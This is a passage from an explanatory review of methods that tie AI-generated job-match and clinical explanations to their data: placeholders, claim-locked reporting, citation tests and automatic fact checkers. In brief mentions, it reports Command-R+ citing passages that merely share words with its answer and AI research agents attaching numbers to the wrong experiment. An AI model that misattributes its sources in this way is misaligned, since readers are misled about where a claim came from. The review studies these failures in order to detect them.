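| Placeholder | Words on the screen | Where the link leads |
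|---|---|---|
| candidate.bookkeeping.years | 3 | Candidate's record, years of experience |
| candidate.bookkeeping.label | bookkeeping | Candidate's record, list of skills |
| vacancy.bookkeeping.years | 2 | Vacancy's record, minimum experience |

The model never types the 3, so it can't miscopy the 3 as a 5. If the model names a field that doesn't exist, the program prints "undefined", which looks bad but is easy to notice. The program can also calculate, so a placeholder that subtracts 2 from 3 would print 1 and link to both fields.

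A word's ending can depend on the sentence around it, so the program can't always insert a value unchanged. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) describes a program that adds the endings, for example turning the German name Fehling into Fehlings. It also records where each inserted value begins and ends, so the link covers exactly those characters.

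In SymGen's direct version, the model writes text with placeholders from the start. In the two-step version, it writes ordinary prose first and then rewrites it with placeholders. The two-step version should read as well as ordinary prose, but it uses about twice as many tokens, and the draft may contain something that no data field can supply. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested it only with GPT-4 because GPT-3.5 often skipped the first step despite its instructions.

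They compared the results with ordinary writing on two tasks, short biographies of invented people and reports of basketball games. The scores below are BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text.

| Task and model | Examples in the prompt | Ordinary writing | Direct | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT-3.5 | 0 | 31.2 | 26.6 | not tested |
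| Biographies, GPT-3.5 | 2 | 31.0 | 32.4 | not tested |
| Biographies, GPT-4 | 0 | 30.1 | 33.3 | 35.0 |
| Biographies, GPT-4 | 2 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 37.6 |
| Basketball, GPT-3.5 | 0 | 5.9 | 5.1 | not tested |
| Basketball, GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12.3 | 9.1 | not tested |
| Basketball, GPT-4 | 0 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| Basketball, GPT-4 | 1 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 8.3 |

Placeholders lowered the score for the biographies only when GPT-3.5 had no examples to follow. They lowered it every time for the basketball reports, whose records have far more fields, though the two-step version scored close to ordinary writing. BLEU penalises any wording that differs from the reference, so gaps of a point or two are weak evidence of which text a reader would prefer. A candidate's record is probably more like the biography records than the basketball tables.

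Placeholders could also make a weaker model worse at the task itself. On 32 questions about company finances, with no examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 gave 30 acceptable answers in ordinary prose but only 21 with direct placeholders. GPT-4 gave 30 in prose and 28 with placeholders. These models date from 2023, and current ones should handle the format much more easily.

### Whether the links are right

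A link can point to the wrong field even if the sentence is true. If the record gives three years for both bookkeeping and payroll, a placeholder for the payroll figure would still print the right number in a sentence about bookkeeping.

To count such errors, three of the researchers judged every reference in 20 basketball reports, making 9,068 judgements. They agreed 97.8% of the time. The references were correct in 99.8% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 99.5% with GPT-4. For comparison, the researchers searched the finished text for each value in the record and linked every match to that value's field. Those links were correct in only 35% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 46% with GPT-4.

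Finding the source of each value after the text is written is hard with basketball data, because the same small numbers recur throughout the tables. A 12 could be one player's points or another's rebounds. In a candidate's record, "bookkeeping" may occur only once, so a search would probably link skills much more accurately than it linked scores, and SymGen's advantage would shrink, although years and dates would still be hard to link.

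The same weakness shows up in recent AI-written research. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numerical claims in papers by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Checking only that a number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. So a recruiter who finds "3 years" in the database still has to check what the three years refer to.

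Even perfect references leave the rest of the sentence unchecked. In "she managed bookkeeping for 3 years", the links for "bookkeeping" and "3" may both be right while "managed" is invented. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. An agency could reduce the risk by scanning the text between placeholders for names of skills and qualifications, but this scan would miss "managed".

### From fixed values to fixed claims

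Later methods move more of the decisions from the model to the program. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) proposed that the program displaying the text should check each number against a database entry before marking it as verified. The rules can allow rounding, so that economic growth of 5.7% may appear as 6%. Any number without a matching entry appears unmarked, and the model can't add the mark itself. This guarantee follows from the design and holds for any model, but it covers only numbers, so a sentence containing a verified number can still be false.

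Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, tested how much fixing the values achieves, using two 2026 models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models wrote reports of statistical results from brain imaging and clinical trials. In the hybrid template method, which resembles SymGen, the model chose what to put into fixed slots and a program wrote it out. In claim-locked reporting, a program first assembled whole claims, each with a source, its numbers, a direction (whether a treatment raised or lowered something) and a limit on how strongly the report could state it. The model then wrote only the connecting prose.

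| Method | What the model decides | Overlap in numbers between runs, brain imaging | Overlap in numbers between runs, trials | Trial reports with the direction reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free writing | Everything | 32.3% | 74.7% | 14 of 117 |
| Hybrid template | What fills the slots | 61.1% | 79.5% | 17 of 119 |
| Claim-locked | Connecting prose | 98.5% | 100% | 0 of 116 |

The last column leaves out reports with no clear direction. Slots were no better than free writing at preserving the direction, and the difference between 14 and 17 could easily be chance. The zero for claim-locked reporting is to be expected, because the program received the correct direction and printed it. The more useful finding is that the hybrid template reversed 14% of results while working from the same record.

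Two reports can select different true findings, so a low overlap between runs isn't necessarily an error. In recruitment, though, it would mean that two recruiters who open the same match could read different reasons for it.

In an imaging comparison of obese and normal-weight people, 10,041 brain connections differed between the groups, but only 8 did after the researchers adjusted for body mass index. A report that gives only the first number cites its source accurately but suggests a far stronger finding than the analysis supports.

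The equivalent for the accounts assistant would be three years of bookkeeping that ended in 2011. A placeholder for the number would still let the model call her an experienced bookkeeper. A locked claim would tie the three years to their dates and rule out that description. The agency would have to define such rules for each kind of claim, which is more work than naming fields. An error in the database would still appear in the explanation.

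### A field and a passage

All of these links lead back to structured data. With them, the recruiter could see that "bookkeeping" came from the agency's database and would know not to look for it in the CV. But the claim would remain ungrounded, because the CV still wouldn't mention bookkeeping. An employer or candidate without access to the database couldn't open the link.

A stricter design would require every placeholder to reference both a field and a passage in the document. Suppose the CV contains the line about purchase and sales ledgers but gives no dates.

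| Part of the claim | Field | Passage in the CV | What the program prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has done bookkeeping | Skill: bookkeeping | "kept the purchase and sales ledgers" | "bookkeeping", with both links |
| For 3 years | Years: 3 | None | "3 years, according to the agency's records" |

The program, not the model, now decides how to present an item that appears only in the record. It can label the item, as here, or refuse to print it. An invented skill has no field, so it can't fill a placeholder. Using two references also keeps the parts of a claim separate, which a single link on the whole sentence would not do.

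*Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes a system that summarises several documents at once. A model splits each document into short claims and copies the words that support each one. As in *GraphRAGProv*, a program then searches for the quotation, but this one drops any claim whose quotation it can't find. Every sentence in the summary can therefore be traced to a real passage, though Guan notes that the model may have misread it or the program may have found the same words in the wrong place.

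Guan also compared this with a version that wrote the summary first and added citations afterwards. Citing first guaranteed that a link existed but did not make the citations more accurate. The program's check is therefore useful, but it can't replace a test for entailment.

*TRACER* (2026), a method for AI agents that use tools such as web search, comes close to the double reference. The model must name the tool output that each sentence relies on and quote part of it exactly. It must also state how the sentence relates to the quotation, for example by repeating, compressing or drawing an inference from it. The inference label would help a recruiter, who could see that "bookkeeping" is inferred from the line about ledgers and judge whether the inference is fair.

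The instructions for *TRACER* require at least one source for every sentence. For job explanations, citing a passage should be optional. If a model has to cite a passage for a skill the CV lacks, it will tend to pick the closest line. The recruiter would then see two links and trust a claim that should have carried a warning.

The double reference also does not resolve the conflict between grounded and faithful explanations, so the agency still has to choose whether to omit or label an item that appears only in the record.

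### Training as a cause and a remedy

Placeholders restrict what a model can write, but what it tends to write also depends on its training. Its training examples can lead it to add facts that its sources lack.

Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, found many such examples in MIMIC-III, the intensive-care database used in the audits above. They wanted to train models to summarise a hospital stay from the notes written during it, using the summaries clinicians wrote at discharge as the target output. Only 41% of the roughly one million sentences in those summaries counted as supported by the notes.

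Software made that judgement. For each summary sentence, it selected up to five sentences from the notes that best covered the same content. It then extracted the diagnoses, drugs, procedures, treatments and tests mentioned in the summary sentence. The sentence counted as supported if the notes contained all of these items and if its BERTScore precision, a measure of similarity in meaning, was at least 0.75 against the selected sentences. One summary stated that staff had removed a chest tube "without complications". The notes recorded the removal but not the absence of complications, so the sentence counted as unsupported.

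The 41% is only an estimate, because a correct paraphrase can score below 0.75 and a sentence can pass the test with a detail that the notes lack. The paper's example of a supported sentence places a patient in the cardiac catheterisation laboratory, which the matching passages don't mention.

An unsupported sentence can still be true, because a clinician who has treated the patient may know things that nobody wrote down. But a model trained on these pairs doesn't have that knowledge. It learns that a good summary mentions drugs and events that don't appear in the notes, and it can imitate that only by inventing some. A recruitment agency would create the same problem by training a model on explanations that its consultants wrote after phoning the candidates.

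Adams and colleagues could have deleted the unsupported sentences, but that would have left little to learn from. They trained a second model to revise them instead:

1. They took the supported sentences and had a model corrupt them by deleting words and swapping in related medical terms. This produced realistic sentences that the notes did not support.
2. They trained the reviser to recover the original sentence from the corrupted one and the matching passages. In some examples they replaced the corrupted sentence with an unrelated one from the same summary, so that the reviser also learned to discard a sentence completely.
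3. They showed it bad revisions too, and trained it to make those less likely.
4. For each of the 595,000 unsupported sentences, the reviser wrote ten versions that copied different amounts from the notes. A scoring rule chose one, mainly for its similarity to the notes.

They then trained summarising models on the original, filtered and revised texts. A clinician rated ten summaries from each of three models on a scale from 1 to 5.

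| Training texts | Medical terms absent from the notes | Sentences judged to be entailed | Consistency with the notes (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8% | 48.4% | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Poorly supported summaries removed | 18.4% | 61.6% | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Revised | 5.6% | 76.3% | 3.5 | 2.7 |

Another version of the revised texts, which stayed closer to the notes' wording, reduced the share of absent terms to 3.8%. The revised texts also helped the models cover more of the supported terms in the clinicians' summaries, whereas filtering slightly reduced that coverage.

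These gains are large, but the automatic figures probably overstate them, because the researchers used similar measures to choose the revisions. The clinician's ratings are more independent, though they come from one person and ten cases. The clinician also rated the revised summaries as less coherent, possibly because the reviser worked on one sentence at a time.

A revision can also pass the test but be wrong. In the paper's opening example, the reviser removes a cough medicine that the notes don't mention and writes that the patient was on BiPAP, a form of breathing support, when she arrived on the ward. According to the notes, she had come off it before the transfer. Every medical term in the new sentence appears in the notes, but the sentence seems to contradict them.

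*Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (Adams, 2024) reports that two newer language models, Mistral and Zephyr, were still "highly prone to entity hallucinations" after training on hospital summaries. Adams improved them by marking the important terms in the notes and having the model list the ones it would use before it wrote each sentence. This resembles using a placeholder, because the model chooses a source item before writing the prose. Both were small models from 2023, so their error rates can't be used to estimate those of the best models of 2026.

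Training can also teach a model to cite. *GenProve* (2026) first trains a model on more than 12,000 examples in which every sentence of an answer comes with its source sentences and the type of relation between them. A second stage rewards the model for both the content of the answer and the accuracy of its sources. If only the sources were rewarded, the model could do well by copying a passage that doesn't answer the question.

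### Citations the model did not need

A passage can support a claim without having influenced it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues apply the distinction between grounded and faithful to citations in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025). If a model already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany, it can answer from memory and then cite any document that agrees. The citation is correct, but it misleads readers who assume the answer came from that document.

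They tested Command-R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The model answered questions using five retrieved passages. They then took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, added it to the end of another passage, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*. After they added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited that passage too.

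When the model repeated its original phrase, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage came from an unrelated question, 57% if the model had considered the passage relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. These rates apply only to passages that the researchers had altered, so the 57% is not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

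The experiment counts citations to the Nixon passage, which are wrong, but the worry was about correct citations to passages the model didn't use. The results show that the model sometimes cites a passage because the words match. Some of its correct citations may well have arisen in the same way, but the experiment can't count them. The researchers tested only one model, in a compressed form.

Word matching can undermine the double reference. A model could take "bookkeeping" from the database, look for a passage to pair with it, and choose "sold bookkeeping software to small firms", which contains the word but describes selling software.

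In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Parameswaran (2026) proposes a stricter test. A passage counts as the source only if the model gives the same answer when it reads that passage alone, and the system looks for the smallest passage that passes. If the question is whether the candidate has kept books, the line about selling software should fail. But when a fact appears in both the database and the CV, the model could give the same answer from either copy, so a passage from the CV can pass even though the model may not have relied on it.

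### Explanations built from the model's reasons

A language model that explains a recommender's ranking can report the reason for that ranking only if it receives the reason. In *FIRE*, Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025) built a system that gives the model this reason, and tested the system on reviews of hotels, restaurants and films.

A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, first extracts from past reviews what each customer wants and what each product offers, and the system groups similar phrases. A scoring model built from decision trees then uses these groups to predict whether the customer will like the product. A method called SHAP calculates how much each group contributed to the prediction. The language model receives the names of the most influential groups and the predicted opinion, and writes an explanation of 20 to 30 words.

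SHAP averages a feature's effect over the different orders in which the features could be added. Suppose a candidate's score is 0.3 with no information, 0.6 with bookkeeping alone, 0.4 with the diploma alone and 0.8 with both. Bookkeeping adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.35. The diploma adds 0.1 or 0.2, so its value is 0.15. The two values sum to 0.5, the full rise from 0.3 to 0.8. Unlike an attention weight, a SHAP value can be negative, so it can show that a feature counts against a match.

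FIRE selects features by the size of their SHAP values and ignores the sign. The prompt inputs that Sani and colleagues list include the features' names but not whether each one raised or lowered the score. A feature that lowered the score could therefore appear in the explanation as a reason for the recommendation.

With this design, FIRE's predictions were still about as accurate as the best rival's. On a scale where 1 is perfect, FIRE scored 0.73 for hotels, 0.72 for films and 0.65 for restaurants, while the best rival scored 0.74, 0.72 and 0.63. Sani and colleagues also compared the needs and features in each explanation with those in the customer's actual review, and FIRE's explanations usually matched more often than its rivals' did. This shows that the explanations were relevant to customers, but it doesn't test whether they were faithful, which depends on SHAP and on whether the language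 model's text accurately reflects its inputs.

The strongest competing method, PRAG, retrieves sentences from past reviews and uses them to write its explanations. Sani and colleagues describe PRAG as faithful to the data and FIRE as faithful to the model. In their hotel examples, PRAG mentions a leaky shower, and FIRE refers to quality and reliable service. A guest could look for the leaky shower in the reviews, but "reliable service" has no single source because it is the name of a group of phrases.

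A job recommender could combine the two approaches. SHAP would choose which fields to mention, and each would become a placeholder with a link to the database and, where possible, to the CV. The recruiter would then see which fields influenced the score and where each came from. Developers of a graph-based system such as OKRA would first need an equally trustworthy way to measure what influenced the score.

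### What these tests can establish about readers

Controlled tests of generation are useful for ruling out designs before anyone has to use them. If a model links every third number to the wrong field, researchers can see that the links are unreliable without running a study with recruiters. Because the data stay the same, they can also tell whether an improvement comes from the placeholders or from an easier set of candidates.

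They can't show whether a recruiter opens a link, understands that it leads to the database and not to the CV, or notices that "managed" has no link. Accurate links might even make her check the unlinked words less carefully. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues needed a separate timed test with 60 people to learn whether references helped anyone check a text. Sani and colleagues asked 18 people to rate how well the language model had done its tasks, but not to use the explanations to make a decision. *PaperTrail* (2026), which presents an interface for checking answers about research papers, observes that most work on citing sources treats it as a back-end or benchmarking problem.

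The choice of data also limits what we can learn from these experiments. A basketball table is the official account of the game, so a reader who follows a link to the right cell has confirmed the claim. But a link to the agency's database shows a recruiter only what someone entered there, which may be wrong.

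## Tests of automatic checkers

A link takes a recruiter to a field or a passage, but somebody still has to decide whether it supports the claim. An agency that writes thousands of explanations can't have people check them all, so developers have built programs to do it. Most of these checkers use a language model, which can be wrong too, so researchers compare its results with people's judgments, or plant errors in a text and count how many it detects.

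### One explanation, two scores

*VeriGraph* (2026), which describes a system for data analysis, sets out the usual procedure. A language model splits the text into atomic claims, the smallest statements that make sense alone, without changing the meaning or adding anything, and drops purely rhetorical or hedging text. For each claim, a program selects the best-matching evidence, for instance evidence that contains the same numbers. A language model then judges whether that evidence is relevant and sufficient. The grounding rate, like groundedness, is the share of claims that the evidence supports.

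Other checkers judge whole sentences. *Wyvern* (2026), which presents a system for writing reports, uses atomic claims because a source may support only part of a sentence. For example, a source may show that someone did bookkeeping but not that they did it for three years.

Suppose the explanation for the accounts assistant reads: "She holds a diploma in business administration, has worked in two offices and has done bookkeeping." Her CV mentions the diploma and both offices, but bookkeeping appears only in the agency's record.

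| Claim | Checked against the CV alone | Checked against the CV and the record |
|---|---|---|
| Holds a diploma in business administration | Supported | Supported |
| Has worked in two offices | Supported | Supported |
| Has done bookkeeping | Not supported | Supported |
| Share supported | 2 of 3 (67%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |

Bookkeeping appears only in the record, so it fails the first check and passes the second. If the language model had instead invented a claim that she speaks German, which neither source mentions, the explanation would score 67% on both checks.

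An agency that checks only against the CV therefore can't tell a claim taken from the database from an invented one. If it checks only against the combined sources, the bookkeeping explanation will get a perfect score even though recruiters won't find some of its claims in the CV. Using both scores separates the two problems. The difference between them, here 33 points, is the share of claims that only the record supports, and the difference between the combined score and 100% is the share that neither source supports.

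The sources can also conflict. If the CV gives two years of bookkeeping and the record gives three, a judge that reads them together has evidence both for and against "three years". Checking each source separately and then combining the verdicts is safer.

Verdicts can also change from one run to the next. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge claims in generated answers against the passages they cited. Sending the same requests again changed 10% to 14% of the verdicts and moved the overall rates by up to four points. If an agency's two scores each moved four points in opposite directions, the gap between them would change by eight points. The agency can remove some of this noise by splitting each explanation into claims once and using that list for both checks.

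Before large language models, researchers faced a similar choice of sources when testing programs that describe a table in words. They compared the output with a reference text. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, found that 62% of the reference texts in a set of Wikipedia biographies contained information missing from the table. Their measure, PARENT, therefore gives credit for phrases that appear in the reference and for phrases whose words appear in the table. In their example, the reference describes Michael Dahlquist as a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm, while the table lists his occupation and his birth in Seattle but no band. On BLEU, which compares a text only with the reference, a text that placed him in the Grateful Dead scored 0.79 and a correct text that called him a drummer from Seattle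 scored 0.73. PARENT ranked the correct text higher, at 0.84 against 0.76. Like the combined check, PARENT accepts support from either source, so it would pass a record-only item.

### Checking hospital notes against tables

Kwon and colleagues built a checker to accompany each of their two audits, in which more than a quarter of the facts in hospital notes disagreed with the tables. Kwon and colleagues designed the earlier one, CheckEHR, as a chain of eight steps:

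1. Split the note into shorter texts by topic.
2. Pick out the facts that a table could confirm.
3. Work out whether the note gives each fact an exact time, a vague one or none.
4. Choose the tables to search.
5. Write each fact as a row of a small table, with its value, unit and time.
6. Compare the row with the note and discard anything that isn't in the note.
7. Convert the row to the database's formats, for example by turning "admission" into a date.
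8. Write a database query and run it.

The sixth step is there because the language model often invented details, such as units, while filling in the rows.

| Model | Examples in the prompt | Recall | Precision | Correct labels among properly identified facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 43% | 43% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 61% | 49% | 86% |
| Llama-3 70B | No | 52% | 38% | 74% |
| Llama-3 70B | Yes | 53% | 43% | 79% |

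The paper's main recall figures, 61% with examples and 52% without, come from different models. Examples helped GPT-3.5 a great deal but barely changed Llama-3's recall. When GPT-3.5 had to do the whole task in one step, its recall was only 10%.

Much of the difficulty was in reading the note. On a quarter of the test notes, GPT-3.5's recall rose to 76% when it received the correct list of facts, 82% when it also received the time types and tables, and 93% when it also received the finished rows.

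Recall here is the share of all human-labelled facts, consistent or not, that the program found and labelled correctly, rather than the share of errors it caught. About 72% of the facts in this dataset agree with the tables, so a program that found every fact and labelled them all consistent would have a recall of about 72% without catching any errors. CheckEHR's 86% on the facts it identified properly is only about 14 percentage points higher.

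EHR-INSPECTOR, the 2026 checker by Kwon and colleagues, lets the language model search the tables itself, using tools like those of the human annotators. The program first splits the note and works out key dates, so that "postoperative day 3" can still be understood in a passage that doesn't mention the operation. It then looks for facts that match items in the patient's own tables, and for facts that match a wider catalogue of medical items, which lets it detect items missing from the patient's tables. It drops past history and future plans, because tables for the current stay would not normally contain them.

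The table compares the two programs on discharge summaries, using the same four models for both.

| Model | Program | Recall, lenient | Precision, lenient | Recall, harsh | Precision, harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | CheckEHR | 29% | 60% | 27% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | EHR-INSPECTOR | 30% | 59% | 27% | 52% |
| MedGemma 27B | CheckEHR | 18% | 55% | 16% | 43% |
| MedGemma 27B | EHR-INSPECTOR | 49% | 45% | 43% | 40% |
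| Qwen3 32B | CheckEHR | 26% | 63% | 23% | 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | EHR-INSPECTOR | 56% | 65% | 51% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | CheckEHR | 49% | 65% | 45% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EHR-INSPECTOR | 77% | 72% | 69% | 63% |

The harsh score counts an answer as correct only if it agrees exactly with the human annotation. The lenient score also accepts a clinically reasonable alternative. For a note that reads "no rash", an annotator might have used the table entry "Rash: none" and the checker "Skin integrity: intact". The checker would then get credit only under the lenient score. The choice of score doesn't change how much evidence a claim needs. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the answers, and people who reviewed a sample of its marks agreed with 99% of them under the harsh score and 95% under the lenient one.

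The new method helped a great deal with the strongest general-purpose model but only a little with the weakest. All four models date from 2025, so current ones may well do better. MedGemma, a medical model, did worse than Qwen3, and Kwon and colleagues conclude that the task requires reasoning over tables as well as medical knowledge.

The most common mistake with every model was to stop searching too early. In recruitment, a checker that did this would report a skill as missing when it is on the second page of the CV. Familiarity with the database seems to have helped the models. When Kwon and colleagues renamed the tables and columns, the lenient F1 score, which combines recall and precision, fell from 74% to 70%. An agency's private database would be equally unfamiliar to the model.

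### Errors planted on purpose

Labelling thousands of facts by hand is slow, so in *CuraView*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) planted errors in real hospital summaries and tested whether a checker could find them. A language model rewrote sentences in seven ways, such as changing a dose of aspirin from 81 mg to 325 mg, turning "no history of diabetes" into a history of diabetes, or inventing an operation. The checker retrieved evidence from a knowledge graph of the patient's records and gave each sentence one of four grades.

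| Grade | Meaning | What it could look like in recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Explicit support | The source lists bookkeeping |
| E2 | Indirect support | The source lists years of work with bookkeeping software, but not bookkeeping |
| E3 | No support | The source contains nothing on the subject |
| E4 | Contradiction | The candidate writes that she has never kept accounts |

The difference between E3 and E4 would help a recruiter, who can phone a candidate about information missing from her CV but should distrust a claim that the CV contradicts. However, CuraView pools tables and texts, so a bookkeeping entry found only in the database would get an E1. An agency would have to grade each claim separately against the CV and the database record.

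Ye and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on planted errors from 200 patients and tested it on 1,103 sentences from 50 other patients. After training, it found 91% of the contradictions, up from 43%, and 77% of its contradiction flags were correct.

Ye and colleagues compare the trained model's F1 score of 0.83 with 0.64 and 0.63 for two simpler checkers that had no graph. They present this comparison as isolating the value of the graph, but the simpler checkers also used a different model, Qwen3-Plus, which had no training for the task. When CuraView used Qwen3-Plus too, it scored only 0.66 on all planted errors. This suggests that the graph contributed little and that most of the lead came from training the model on errors from the same generator that produced the test.

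Reviewers who manually checked a sample agreed with about 97% of the labels, but the labels record only what the researchers changed. Real summaries can already contain unsupported statements, as Adams and colleagues found in MIMIC-III. If a checker correctly flagged one, the flag would presumably be counted as a false alarm.

Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, also trained models on planted errors, in their case to compare a set of triples with a text. The model labels each triple as correct, incorrect or omitted from the text, and lists any extra facts that the text adds. Two scores follow from the counts:

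precision = correct / (correct + incorrect + extra)

recall = correct / (correct + incorrect + omitted)

If a text states three triples correctly, gets one wrong, omits one and adds two facts, its precision is 3/6, or 50%, and its recall is 3/5, or 60%.

The next table compares one of the trained models, based on Qwen3-8B, with GPT-5.1, which received only instructions.

| Test | XQDT (Qwen3-8B) | GPT-5.1 |
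|---|---|---|
| Planted omissions (F1) | 97% | 82% |
| Planted wrong facts (F1) | 97% | 78% |
| Planted extra facts (F1) | 79% | 18% |
| Correlation with human precision scores | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Correlation with human recall scores | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Natural errors in machine-written text (F1) | 69% | 68% |

XQDT has a large lead on planted errors but almost none on natural ones. GPT-5.1's 18% on planted errors may partly reflect wording, because that test required a triple that matched the answer exactly. Extra facts were the hardest errors for both models. A checker can copy an omitted triple from the data, but it has to find an extra fact in the text and write the triple itself.

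Comparing an explanation with the record in this way would mark the bookkeeping claim as correct, which doesn't help a recruiter who has only the CV. But an agency could compare the record with the CV instead. Every triple labelled "omitted" would then be a record-only item, and XQDT is best at finding omissions. XQDT would need testing on real CVs first, because they are far longer than the descriptions used in training.

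Efimov-Zhang and colleagues also used the labels as feedback, giving a language model the list of errors and having it revise its output up to three times. When the task was to extract triples from text, the F1 score for exact matches rose by as much as 9.9 points, from 41% to 51%. When the task was to write text from triples, which is closer to writing explanations, the gains were tiny because the original texts were already good. chrF++, a measure of similarity to the reference texts, rose from 69.2 to at most 69.6 with the two models in the main results. Asking a model to criticise and revise its own text without the checker lowered BLEU from 53.8 to 51.5 with one model and to 47.3 with another.

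Unlike scoring alone, feedback of this kind can introduce mistakes, because the language model may rewrite a correct sentence that the checker wrongly flagged.

### Hiding the citation

In *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025) tested citations indirectly. They had language models explain the verdicts on 100 fact-checked claims, citing numbered passages of evidence. They then hid every citation of one passage and asked people to pick the sentences that should cite it, instead of asking directly whether the passage supports a sentence. If the original citations were right, people should pick the sentences that originally cited the passage.

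Five people judged each explanation. GPT-4's citations had an F1 score of 0.63 when people had chosen the evidence and 0.74 when GPT-4 had chosen it. GPT-3.5 scored just over 0.5 and Llama 2 scored 0.49 in both cases.

Xing and colleagues then gave the same task to automatic judges. GPT-4's judgements agreed most closely with the people's, at 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two smaller models trained to recognise entailment reached only 0.34 and 0.29. They processed one sentence at a time, so they had no context for working out what "such posts" referred to, whereas GPT-4 processed the whole explanation. An agency that splits explanations into claims has to make sure that each claim still makes clear what words like "she" and "this role" refer to.

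The automatic judges could also test every citation, whereas people had tested only one per explanation. With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4's explanations now scored higher with evidence chosen by people (0.67) than with evidence GPT-4 had chosen (0.60). But the results depended heavily on the judge. Xing and colleagues called an explanation fully attributed if its citations passed a set threshold. Of the same GPT-4 explanations, based on evidence chosen by people, 31% passed with GPT-4 as the judge, 66% with GPT-3.5 and 19% with Mistral.

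Restoring a hidden citation is also easier than establishing that it supports the claim. If an explanation cites the CV line "sold bookkeeping software to small firms" for the claim that the candidate has done bookkeeping, a judge may well restore the citation because no other sentence in the explanation fits that line as well, even though selling the software doesn't show that the candidate has done bookkeeping. The people in the study could answer that no sentence fitted, which reduces the problem but relies on them to notice the lack of support.

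### Whether an inference counts as support

All these checkers need a rule for claims that go slightly beyond the source. *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) applies a strict one in a system that drafts, checks and corrects clinical summaries. The system's judge accepts a statement only if the source document supports it explicitly and unambiguously, and may not rely on clinical knowledge or plausible inference. Piya and Beheshti argue that a fluent but undocumented diagnosis can misrepresent the patient and mislead whoever makes the next decision.

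To test the system, 23 people compared an ordinary draft with the corrected version for three clinical notes. They rated the severity of unsupported content from 1 to 5, giving the drafts 3.7 to 4.1 and the corrected versions 1.9 to 2.1. This is good evidence that the system removes material that readers consider unsupported. It is weaker evidence for the strict rule, because nobody tried the same system with a looser one. All the drafts contained some unsupported content, so the ratings also don't measure how often the strict rule deletes something useful.

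*Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), by Augnito Research, argues that strict checking mislabels ordinary medical reasoning as hallucination. The researchers generated notes from 100 doctor-patient conversations. A judge that accepted only explicit statements flagged 35.2% of the content. A second judge, which also accepted paraphrases and reasonable medical inferences, flagged 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators flagged.

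In one conversation, a patient described burning stomach pain after meals and six months of daily ibuprofen, and the doctor ordered a test for ulcer-causing bacteria. The strict judge rejected the diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease because the doctor never named it. It also rejected "postprandial pain" because the patient had described pain after meals, and "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name Zestril. Both judges rejected a family history of colorectal cancer, which had no basis in the conversation.

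The fall from 35% to 9% overstates the effect of inference, because the second judge also differed in other ways. It could look up medical terms and drug names, and it compared each claim with facts from every section of the note. Even a demanding reader would accept that Zestril is lisinopril, since confirming it only requires looking up the name. Similar averages also don't prove that the second judge and the human annotators flagged the same claims.

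A tolerant judge might accept unsupported details like those in the example note, which describes the patient as 54 years old with a 15 pack-year history of smoking. The published conversation gives no age, and the patient mentions fifteen years of smoking but not how many packs a day, which is needed to calculate pack-years.

Evidence from CV summaries also suggests that automatic checkers flag too much. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used an entailment checker on these summaries and re-examined 50 of the flagged sentences. Most were paraphrases of the CV, so the paper treats the number of flags as an upper limit on unsupported content. The checker in *VERITYGATE* (2026) rejected values that all three human raters had accepted, mainly because it treated equal numbers written differently, such as 2400.0 and 2400.00, as mismatches.

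Now suppose an explanation reads "five years of bookkeeping, so knows spreadsheets". The CV states the five years of bookkeeping but never mentions spreadsheets.

| Claim | Explicit support only | Reasonable inference allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Has five years of bookkeeping | Supported | Supported |
| Knows spreadsheets | Not supported | Supported |
| Share supported | 50% | 100% |

The strict verdict is right under the entailment test, because a bookkeeper can spend five years in accounting software without opening a spreadsheet. But the claim is quite different from an invention, because the recruiter can tell from the word "so" that it is an inference and decide whether to accept it or ask. A checker that splits the sentence into separate claims may drop that word, so that the judge is given only "knows spreadsheets".

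A more tolerant rule wouldn't help an item that appears only in the database pass a check against the CV. If the five years appeared only in the database, there would be no basis in the CV for inferring anything about spreadsheets, so both claims would fail against the CV under either rule.

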